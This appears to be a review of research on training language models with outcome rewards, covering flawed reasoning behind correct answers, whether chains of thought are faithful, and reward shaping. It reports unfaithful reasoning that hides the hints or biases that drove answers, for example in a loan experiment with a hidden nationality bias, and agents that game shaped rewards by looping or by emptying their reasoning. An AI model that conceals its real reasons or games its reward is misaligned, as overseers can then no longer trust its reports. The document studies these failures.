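These results depend on a small, 8-billion-parameter language model that judged whether each chain of thought was correct. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each chain and manually checked its verdicts on some of the hardest problems. The trained model stayed ahead on AIME even when a chain counted as correct only if it passed every time. Repeated runs might not reveal a systematic bias, though, such as a tendency to pass chains written in the style of trained models.

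### Newer measurements

Flawed reasoning behind right answers was still common in 2026. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of open-weight language models to examine 1,920 solutions by Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super to the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Of the 1,536 solutions with the right answer, the jury found at least one defect in 505, or 33%.

| Final answer | Defects per solution | Fatal defects per solution |
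|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The large difference between right and wrong answers fits Wen and colleagues' assumption that valid reasoning succeeds more often. When the jury found a fatal defect behind a right answer, the model may have guessed well or later found another route, or the jury may have been mistaken. On a benchmark where people had marked the wrong steps, similar juries found about three quarters of them, and about a fifth of the steps they flagged were fine. The Nemotron solutions also averaged 13,000 tokens, which left plenty of room for a slip that didn't affect the result.

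*Reasoning Jury* covers a strong model on hard problems, while *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These smaller models gave flawed reasoning for 50% to 69% of their right answers. The average was 55% on GSM8K and 68% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and the highest figure was 84%, for a Qwen model on HotpotQA. The GSM8K average is several times higher than the figures of Uesato and colleagues, but the standards differ. Uesato and colleagues counted major mistakes that people had found, whereas the newer study counted every solution that scored below 0.8 on a measure of reasoning quality. A right answer can therefore be weak evidence of good reasoning, but the study doesn't show whether outcome rewards caused the flaws.

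*PRO-Step* (2026) gives a more direct measurement. It trains models to answer questions by searching for documents in several steps. When it selected successful attempts by the final answer alone, 19.8% of them contained a flawed intermediate step, compared with 10.7% when a step-scoring model guided the selection. The comparison somewhat favours the second method, because the model that judged the flaws used the same criteria that had trained the step scorer. But the first figure is still informative about outcome rewards, because it means the model was given a flawed step to imitate in about one in five examples.

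### When the answer is a proof

A proof is a stricter test of the steps because it has no short final answer that can be right by luck. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), in most cases within hours of the problems' release. Students qualify through competitions such as the AIME, but the USAMO requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs, two for each problem.

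The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer. One of those seven, the original DeepSeek-R1, could solve most of the AIME problems from the same year. Some of this gap is due to USAMO problems being harder, so the gap doesn't measure how many of the AIME answers had bad reasoning behind them.

The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic, and most often failed because of faulty logic or unjustified steps. They frequently noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. This is a good way to find a numerical answer, and an outcome reward gives it full credit, but it doesn't prove the pattern holds. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, but then gave only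 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a clearly marked final answer.

They also tried to replace the human graders with language models, which had the marking scheme and a correct solution. Two of the three models consistently inflated scores, by a factor of up to 22. The third, OpenAI's o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a related weakness. Models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify their verdict. A correct verdict, like a correct final answer, can therefore hide poor reasoning.

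Models have since become far better at writing proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USAMO, equivalent to 40 points out of 42 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). In June 2026, mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research-level problems in the First Proof project. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that at least one system gave an essentially correct proof, with at most minor, easily fixed flaws, for six or seven of them. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The best system used the same model but let it consult models from other companies when it was stuck.

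So the failures of 2025 didn't reflect a permanent limit on what language models can prove. It is harder to say how much of the progress came from outcome rewards, because developers have also begun to reward whole proofs, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2. Howlett also describes systems in which some models check others' work and return it for improvement.

### Right diagnoses for the wrong reasons

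In medicine, a model can recognise a disease from a few obvious signs and get the rest of its explanation wrong. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a model that diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy, although experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning. If both figures cover the same cases, the diagnosis was wrong in only 5% of them, so at least 63% combined a right diagnosis with a wrong step, which is about two thirds of all the right diagnoses.

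*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied where such errors occur when models answer questions about medical images. Another language model compared each sentence of the reasoning with an expert's explanation. The earlier the first invalid step came, the more likely the final answer was to be wrong. After the first mistake, the models also made more mistakes in attempts that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a right one.

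This supports the assumption that valid reasoning succeeds more often, but some of the correlation comes from how the steps were judged. The judge had the right answer and counted a step as valid if it explicitly mentioned that answer, which happens more often in attempts that end correctly. A medical student who rated 355 of the steps agreed with the judge on 85% of them.

Jung and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises invalid steps more heavily the earlier they occur, but only when the final answer is wrong. Before training, 58.6% of first failures came in the early part of the reasoning. That share fell to 21.6% with GRPO and to 13.4% with the new method. The GRPO training may not have rewarded answers alone, so its improvement isn't clear evidence for an outcome reward. The new method raised average accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points over GRPO, so an outcome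 reward would barely have reflected the improvement in the early steps.

Sometimes an outcome reward even favours the worse reasoning. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two models misread the same mammogram as normal. The correct label was category 0 on the standard BI-RADS scale, which means the patient needs further imaging. One model correctly answered 0, even though this contradicted its own reading. The other, Google's MedGemma, answered 1, the category for a normal result, which followed from its reading but was wrong.

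Training can make such contradictions more common. In *Act as you think*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that as the reward for accuracy rose, models paid less attention to the medical image and more often gave answers that didn't follow from their reasoning. The problem was worst for types of image that the base model understood poorly, such as ultrasound. One would expect the theorem's assumption to be weakest there, since a model that misreads the image gains little by reasoning carefully from what it sees.

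Jiang and colleagues responded by adding a small reward for answers that followed from the reasoning and another for relying on the image. They found that rewarding consistency worked better than asking a judge whether the reasoning was correct. But a model's reasoning and answer can agree and both be wrong. This was the most common result on the BI-RADS task in the mammography study, occurring in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

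## Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A model rewarded only for right answers usually relies on its written reasoning when it can't solve the problem without it, but often ignores it otherwise, since the reward is the same either way. Training can even make the answer depend less on the written reasoning, as it did on 19 of the 40 tasks in one study.

Whether a model uses its written reasoning is a separate question from whether that reasoning is valid, since a model can ignore valid steps or rely on invalid ones. Experimenters therefore test for use by altering the text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced two such tests. In one, the experimenters cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In the other, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue.

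### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the first test into a score called the causal importance of reasoning. They cut the text after each token, force an answer, and record how probable the model's eventual answer is at that point. They then compare this probability, pₖ, with the probability after the full text, p_T:

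causal importance = average over all cuts of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the eventual answer or anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical coins to 1 for coins that always land differently.

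Suppose two models answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24, and an experimenter cuts their reasoning at four points:

| Text kept | Model that calculates: chance of 408 | JS | Model that remembers: chance of 408 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10% | 0.76 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Half | 10% | 0.76 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Three quarters | 50% | 0.31 | 90% | 0.05 |
| All | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Causal importance | | 0.46 | | 0.04 |

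The score also depends on where in the text the model reaches its answer. If the first model doubled the length of its text by checking its result, and stayed certain of 408 during the check, its score would fall to 0.23, even though it used its calculation just as much.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the text contains enough information to determine the answer. The experimenters delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. The solution scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, now add them" would score 1, because it includes the numbers needed to get 408. "I will split one number into tens and units, multiply and add" would score 0, because the numbers appear only in the question.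 Sufficiency is the average score, so if seven solutions out of ten score 1, it is 0.7.

Neither measure checks whether the steps are true.

### What training for right answers did

Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators with programs that score the answers. The tasks ranged from geometry and simple equations to rotating matrices and small sudokus. For each task, the researchers trained a separate model on 20,000 examples, using GRPO and rewarding only the answer. They report their main results for Qwen2.5-3B and repeated the training with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and with Llama3.2-3B.

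In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had practically settled on its answer before writing anything. Tasks that started with high scores tended to finish with them (the correlation was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

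Some of the written reasoning became almost empty. On a small sudoku, the model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gave its answer without deducing anything. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the Llama model ended up writing only the placeholder from its instructions, "reasoning process here". The reasoning was just as uninformative when the experimenters trained Qwen models on five of the tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's bias towards short right answers, so that bias doesn't seem to be the cause.

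A simpler explanation is that these tasks don't need written reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about 5 points more accurate on average than those that reasoned first. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned first were about 18 points more accurate.

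Outcome rewards don't guarantee reasoning that matters, as the paper's title says, but much of the evidence comes from puzzles that a model might not need written reasoning to solve. The models were also limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the same kind of training raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

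Even there, reasoning that affects the answer can be invalid. The paper gives an example from after this training in which the model derives the correct area between the lines y = |x| and y = 3 − |x| from a wrong description of the region. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The model describes it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

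### When the answer needs the text

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a model needs its written reasoning. Like the proof about the two-chain puzzle, the argument relies on a transformer having a fixed number of layers. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on long problems. If an experimenter replaces the reasoning with filler, the model has to find the answer within its fixed number of layers, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

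In their main test, a model had to follow a long series of rearrangements of five objects and name the result, out of 60 possibilities. He and colleagues taught small transformers to write down the arrangement after every step, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On series of 32 rearrangements, these models scored 71% to 80%. When the experimenters replaced the written reasoning, the models scored 1.4% to 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most experts believe, no reward could produce a model that beats guessing on long problems of this kind while ignoring its own text.

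A model may be able to solve shorter problems without writing out the steps. Small networks that had learned to answer without writing could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

Erasing the reasoning also greatly reduced accuracy on real maths benchmarks, which have no known ceiling. On MATH-500, four open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME 2024, the largest of them, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points. Models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, even when the reward was random.

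These losses probably overstate how much the problems require written reasoning, because the models had little practice at answering without it. In the rearrangement task, Qwen3 models without their reasoning scored no more than 3% on a series of only four rearrangements, which a tiny network can solve without written reasoning after suitable training. They did equally badly on easier versions that a transformer can in principle solve in one pass. Yu and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect, because their models that answered immediately had been trained to do so.

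Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used the other classic test. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model then reached a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
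| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama relied more on the reasoning they wrote when the task was harder for them. The type of mistake made much less difference. In Gemma, altering a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school problems and 64.5% of the time on longer arithmetic. Some of the BIG-Bench Hard figures are too high because the automatic scoring misread some answers. Human reviewers checked a random sample and put Gemma's rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic scoring. That was still higher than the rates they found for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (zero).

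The third model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and its low figures are harder to interpret. It may have ignored the altered steps, or it may have read them and corrected the mistake. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge which had happened, and the split between the two changed enormously with the wording of the judge's instructions. A test that inserts mistakes can therefore make a model that reads and corrects its reasoning look like one that doesn't use it.

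### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was to show the model some good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if for a student. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the answers, then trained it with the usual outcome reward:

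| Example solutions | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples, but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. This weakens the claim that these tasks don't need written reasoning. The original model did as well without written reasoning as with it, but perhaps only because it didn't know how to reason about such tasks in writing. As in the experiments on weak supervision, examples of full reasoning gave the outcome reward something better to reinforce.

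The second remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × sufficiency

or

reward = score for the answer + β × causal importance

To save computation, the experimenters cut the text at only ten points when calculating causal importance for the reward. With α or β equal to 1, both measures rose, whichever one the reward included, and final accuracy stayed about the same. When the model could hardly solve the task, the extra reward didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

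A model could score well on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning. The verifier would then have the question both times and could give the same answer without using the rest of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the trained models with a stricter version of the measure, which first deletes paraphrases of the question from the reasoning. The scores still improved, which suggests that copying wasn't the main reason for the gain.

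Causal importance has a different weakness, since an answer can depend on nonsense. In an example from the paper, a model trained with this reward had to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It named a standard method that fills in two lists, wrote two lists of numbers without showing where they came from, and concluded that the answer was 557.

### Rewarding dependence can backfire

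Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, a separate group from the one that devised these measures, tried both rewards on another model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. A language model judged whether the reasoning behind right answers was valid:

| Reward | Right on new puzzles | Right with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.0% | 15.3% |
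| Answer only | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer and causal importance | 34.2% | 14.3% |
| Answer and sufficiency | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| Answer and order of steps | 46.8% | 19.4% |

Adding causal importance to the reward made the model worse than it had been before training. Its reasoning shrank to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the model trained on answers alone, and only 30% of its texts explicitly derived the answer. The proposed explanation is that a model can raise its score by leaving out useful information. If the text never establishes the answer, the model is partly guessing, and almost any cut to the text will change the guess. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes reduced the share of texts containing words that signal self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", from 18% to 12%, presumably because a model that corrects mistakes is less sensitive to them.

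The last row of the table shows the remedy proposed in *CRoS*, which shuffles the lines of the reasoning without changing their text and rewards right answers that become less probable as a result. It had the best scores, but it improved valid reasoning over the answer-only reward by only 0.6 percentage points on a single attempt and 2 points when averaged over different numbers of attempts. The trained model also became more likely to follow a hint in the question and less likely to decline questions that had no answer.

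Shuffling a model's reasoning probably does not measure whether the model uses it. In maths experiments by He et al., shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 4.5 points, while erasing the reasoning reduced accuracy drastically. With the shuffled text, the model only had to find the sentence containing the answer. A reward for sensitivity to order may encourage well-organised text, which could be valuable for other reasons.

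A model's decision may also depend on whether it writes any reasoning, regardless of its content. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. With its reasoning mode off, the model chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that fell to 23.2%. Removing the reasoning can therefore change a decision by changing how the model operates, even if no particular step mattered. A fairer test of whether the content matters also replaces the reasoning with neutral filler. Mendi and Bent tried a bonus for right decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning short, but the difference in decision quality was within the normal variation between training runs.

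### Does the text give the real reason?

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if that reasoning conceals why the model chose the answer. Researchers usually call a chain of thought faithful if it reveals what led to the answer. In the weak-supervision experiments, the term had a looser meaning, and the reasoning only had to support the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

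They also tracked this figure during outcome-based training on tasks such as maths and programming. It rose considerably at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU's general questions and 20% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. In another experiment, they rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments the models mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

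The figures vary a lot with the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time. Later results on the effect of training also differ. *RFEval* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. In *CRoS*, the answer-only reward slightly lowered how often Gemma acknowledged hints, from 20.2% to 18.8%, while the reward for the order of steps raised it to 34.0%.

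*Do models say what they learn*, a preliminary experiment, trained Qwen2.5-7B to assess loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned to do this about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses slightly exceeded his income. When he was presented as Canadian, the model called the deficit minor.

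The model's recommendation nevertheless depended on what it had written. When the experimenters kept the reasoning but changed the nationality in the application, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% stayed the same. Nationality seems to have already determined the decision, which the written reasoning then passed on to the recommendation. But the model didn't need the text for this, because it gave mostly the same recommendations when it had to answer without writing any reasoning. A test that only deletes text or holds it fixed could easily give the wrong impression of such a model.

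Much of the recent evidence comes from small models. The largest had 7 billion parameters in Yu and colleagues' study and 32 billion in He and colleagues'. Larger models may depend less on the reasoning they write for a given problem. After He and colleagues erased the reasoning, the largest model still solved 33% of MATH-500, more than any of the smaller ones. But people also give stronger models harder problems, and there the models may depend on their written reasoning as much as small models do on school maths.

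### How useless reasoning survives

Training doesn't eliminate text that the model doesn't use. One explanation is that such text is vestigial. GRPO reinforces every token in a successful attempt, so a habit can become established just by accompanying right answers, and it can persist after it stops being useful.

This could also explain why faithfulness rises and then levels off. Early in training, writing out the working makes a right answer more likely, so the reward reinforces it. Later, the model learns to get the right answer just as often without writing out the working. As in Wen and colleagues' theorem, the reward then no longer reinforces useful working more than irrelevant remarks, so the proportions of the two stay roughly the same from then on.

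Nobody has tested this account directly on the models whose faithfulness levelled off. It fits the loan experiment, where the model kept writing assessments although it could decide without them. It also fits *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), which found that a model's reasoning grows longer, peaks and then shrinks as it learns a task. But models don't always keep writing useless text, as the nearly empty sudoku reasoning shows. When the reward favours neither keeping nor dropping the text, it can apparently remain or shrink.

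A penalty for length would probably remove some of the vestigial text, but it might also remove useful steps or push the model to compress its reasoning until people can't follow it. Penalising particular thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them while it continues to act on them.

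## Can extra rewards speed up learning without changing what is best?

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but only those of a special form are guaranteed not to change which policies are best. Rewards of that form can help an agent find deep reasoning, but they can't make it prefer reasoning to a shortcut that earns as much. A reward that does favour reasoning has to change the goal, and the agent may then pursue the new goal in ways the designer didn't intend.

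Adding rewards to make learning faster is called reward shaping. The Sokoban agents' points for single boxes are an example.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

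A puzzle with three states shows the same problem. The agent starts at A, can move back and forth between A and B, and can move from B to the goal, which ends the episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives a penalty of 1. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from A to B. Going from B to A and back now gives penalties of 2 and a bonus of 3, a net gain of 1, so the agent does best by repeating this loop and never reaching the goal.

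The remedy is to subtract the bonus when the agent moves back. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, a number for how promising the state is, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward at every move. Let Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B still adds 3, but moving back subtracts 3, and moving from B to the goal subtracts 5.

| Route | Original reward | With a bonus for progress | With potentials |
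|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| One loop first | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| Two loops first | 5 | 14 | 3 |

With potentials, every total is exactly 2 lower than the original, so the direct route is still best. The difference is the potential of the starting state.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

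F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The bonus at step t counts γᵗ times as much as the first one, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can change it. The same holds from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then following some policy, shaping changes it to

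Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen points out that this equation holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate for the best policies to stay the same. A designer could even assign potentials at random, although the agent would probably take longer to find those policies.

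Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based, other than a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment, but only potential-based ones are safe in all of them.

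### The final potential must be zero

When episodes end, shaping needs one more condition, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't disappear by itself. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one with no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, their returns are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

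Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even when it ends because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

If there is only one possible ending, a non-zero final potential does little harm when γ is 1, because it adds the same amount to every finished episode. With a language model, however, every complete answer is a different final state, so giving well-argued answers a higher final potential than badly argued ones adds a reward for good arguments. That may be sensible, but the theorem no longer covers it.

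### Safe bonuses can still mislead

The theorem covers which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. Ideally, a state's potential would be the highest total reward the agent could expect from that state on. The agent could then recognize a good move from its immediate reward. But anyone who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so designers use estimates such as the distance to the goal.

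Such an estimate can favour the wrong actions early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses an agent crossing a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. Because the final potential has to be zero, dying raises the potential from its negative value to zero, which earns the agent a bonus. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns a bonus of 0.5, while a step in the right direction earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, death and success bring the same total bonus, so only the task reward distinguishes them, and an agent that hasn't yet reached the goal has never received that reward.

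Adding a constant to all the potentials except the final one can remove the bonus for dying, but it also penalizes reaching the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps every potential below 0.9 when the reward for the goal is 1, so reaching the goal always brings a net gain.

The experiments are a good test of the theorem because the potentials were often poor. Simulated robot arms were trained to do things like open a door or a microwave. A small model that understands images judged which of two snapshots was closer to the goal, and the potential was trained on these judgements. They were right between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, compared with about 50% for guessing. Shaping sped up learning on all five tasks in the main comparison. Using the same kind of judgements directly as an extra reward,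 without the potential form, made learning worse on three of the five.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the image model with a program that always gave the wrong judgement. Agents with these reversed potentials started slowly but still learned to open the door. Without the theorem's guarantee, an agent trained on a reward model with every label reversed would probably learn to keep the door shut.

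The potential can change during training, which researchers call dynamic shaping. Bahrpeyma explains that the reward calculation must use the same potential for a state when the agent leaves as it did when the agent arrived. If B's potential is 5 when the agent arrives, the calculation must also use 5 when it leaves, even if the designer has since raised B's potential to 8 for future visits. Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming the usual guarantee when the potential depends on the agent's own changing estimates or policy. A changing reward also gives a neural network a moving target, which the theorem doesn't address.

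### When a language model writes the reward

Designing extra rewards takes skill, so researchers have tried leaving it to language models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds. In some conditions the model then revised its function up to three times, after seeing how an agent had fared with it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded at the end of training:

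| Task | No extra reward | Written once | Written and revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, unlock a door (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

These rewards weren't potential-based, so they weren't guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged, and on the last two tasks the agents did better without them. One function for the key-and-door task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Like the bicycle agent 28 years earlier, the agent learned to go in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

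This table probably overstates the benefit of revision. The model that revised its functions also had a list of common mistakes to avoid, while the model that wrote only once did not. In a fairer comparison that gave both models the same guidance, revision brought no statistically reliable benefit in any of six tests. The list of mistakes seems to account for much of the improvement.

### Finding reasoning without preferring it

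Suppose a language model can answer a type of question either by reasoning or by a shortcut, and the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer. Potential-based shaping lowers the expected reward of both methods by the same amount, so it never changes which one is best:

| Right answers by reasoning | Right answers by shortcut | Best policy, with or without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Reasoning |
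| 90% | 90% | Either |
| 85% | 90% | Shortcut |

Shaping is most useful in the first case. The model may already be able to use the shortcut but almost never complete a chain of valid steps, and a bonus for partial progress could help it learn the better method. In the second case, shaping might affect which method the model learns first, but once the model has settled on the shortcut, switching would not increase its reward. In the third case, more effective training leads to the shortcut more reliably.

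To make reasoning the best policy in the last two cases, the designer has to reward something other than the answer. The model may then learn to produce it in another way. Gemma did this when its reward included causal importance, and its reasoning became shorter and less informative.

### Why GRPO cancels the bonuses

Potential-based shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO if γ is 1 and the final potential is zero. All the answers in a group start from the same question, so shaping adds −Φ(question) to the reward of each. The group's mean changes by the same amount and its standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage stays the same.

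The four answers to 17 × 24 earned rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the potential is the chance of eventually getting the right answer, and it starts at 0.5, shaping subtracts 0.5 from each total reward. The shaped rewards are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1.

For shaping to make a difference, each step has to receive its own credit. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.7 after one correct product, 0.9 after two, 0 after the wrong product in B, and 0.1 after the false first line of D. Each line's credit is the change in this potential, plus the reward if it is the last line:

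| Answer | First line | Second line | Last line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| B: second product wrong | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C: addition wrong | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| D: two errors that cancel | −0.4 | none | +0.9 | +0.5 |

The totals are the same shaped rewards as before, so an algorithm that uses only the totals gets no new information. The credits for single lines show where B and C went wrong, and C's two correct products are no longer penalised. But the largest credit in the table goes to the last line of D, "435 − 17 = 408", which is false. A potential based on the chance of a right answer gives credit to any line that raises that chance, even if the line is invalid.

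Researchers who use shaping to justify credit for individual steps tend to be careful about claiming its guarantee. *TACO* gives credit for a tool call according to how much more accurate a trial answer is after the call than before it. This bonus has the potential-based form, but the method applies it to whole attempts after GRPO's normalisation, and the trial answer only approximates the true value of a state. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue that the approach is sound, not to guarantee the whole method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The ideal potential would rise while the proof is free of errors and collapse at the first mistake, but its exact values are unknown, so the paper treats it as a model of good credit.

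### A reward for better thinking

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim to reward good reasoning without changing the set of best policies. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare pairs of solutions that both had the right answer, based on whether the structure was coherent and free of needless detours and whether the steps were valid and concise. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter "thinking reward model" on about 103,000 of these comparisons.

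The reward for an answer is

r = v × (1 − α + α × q)

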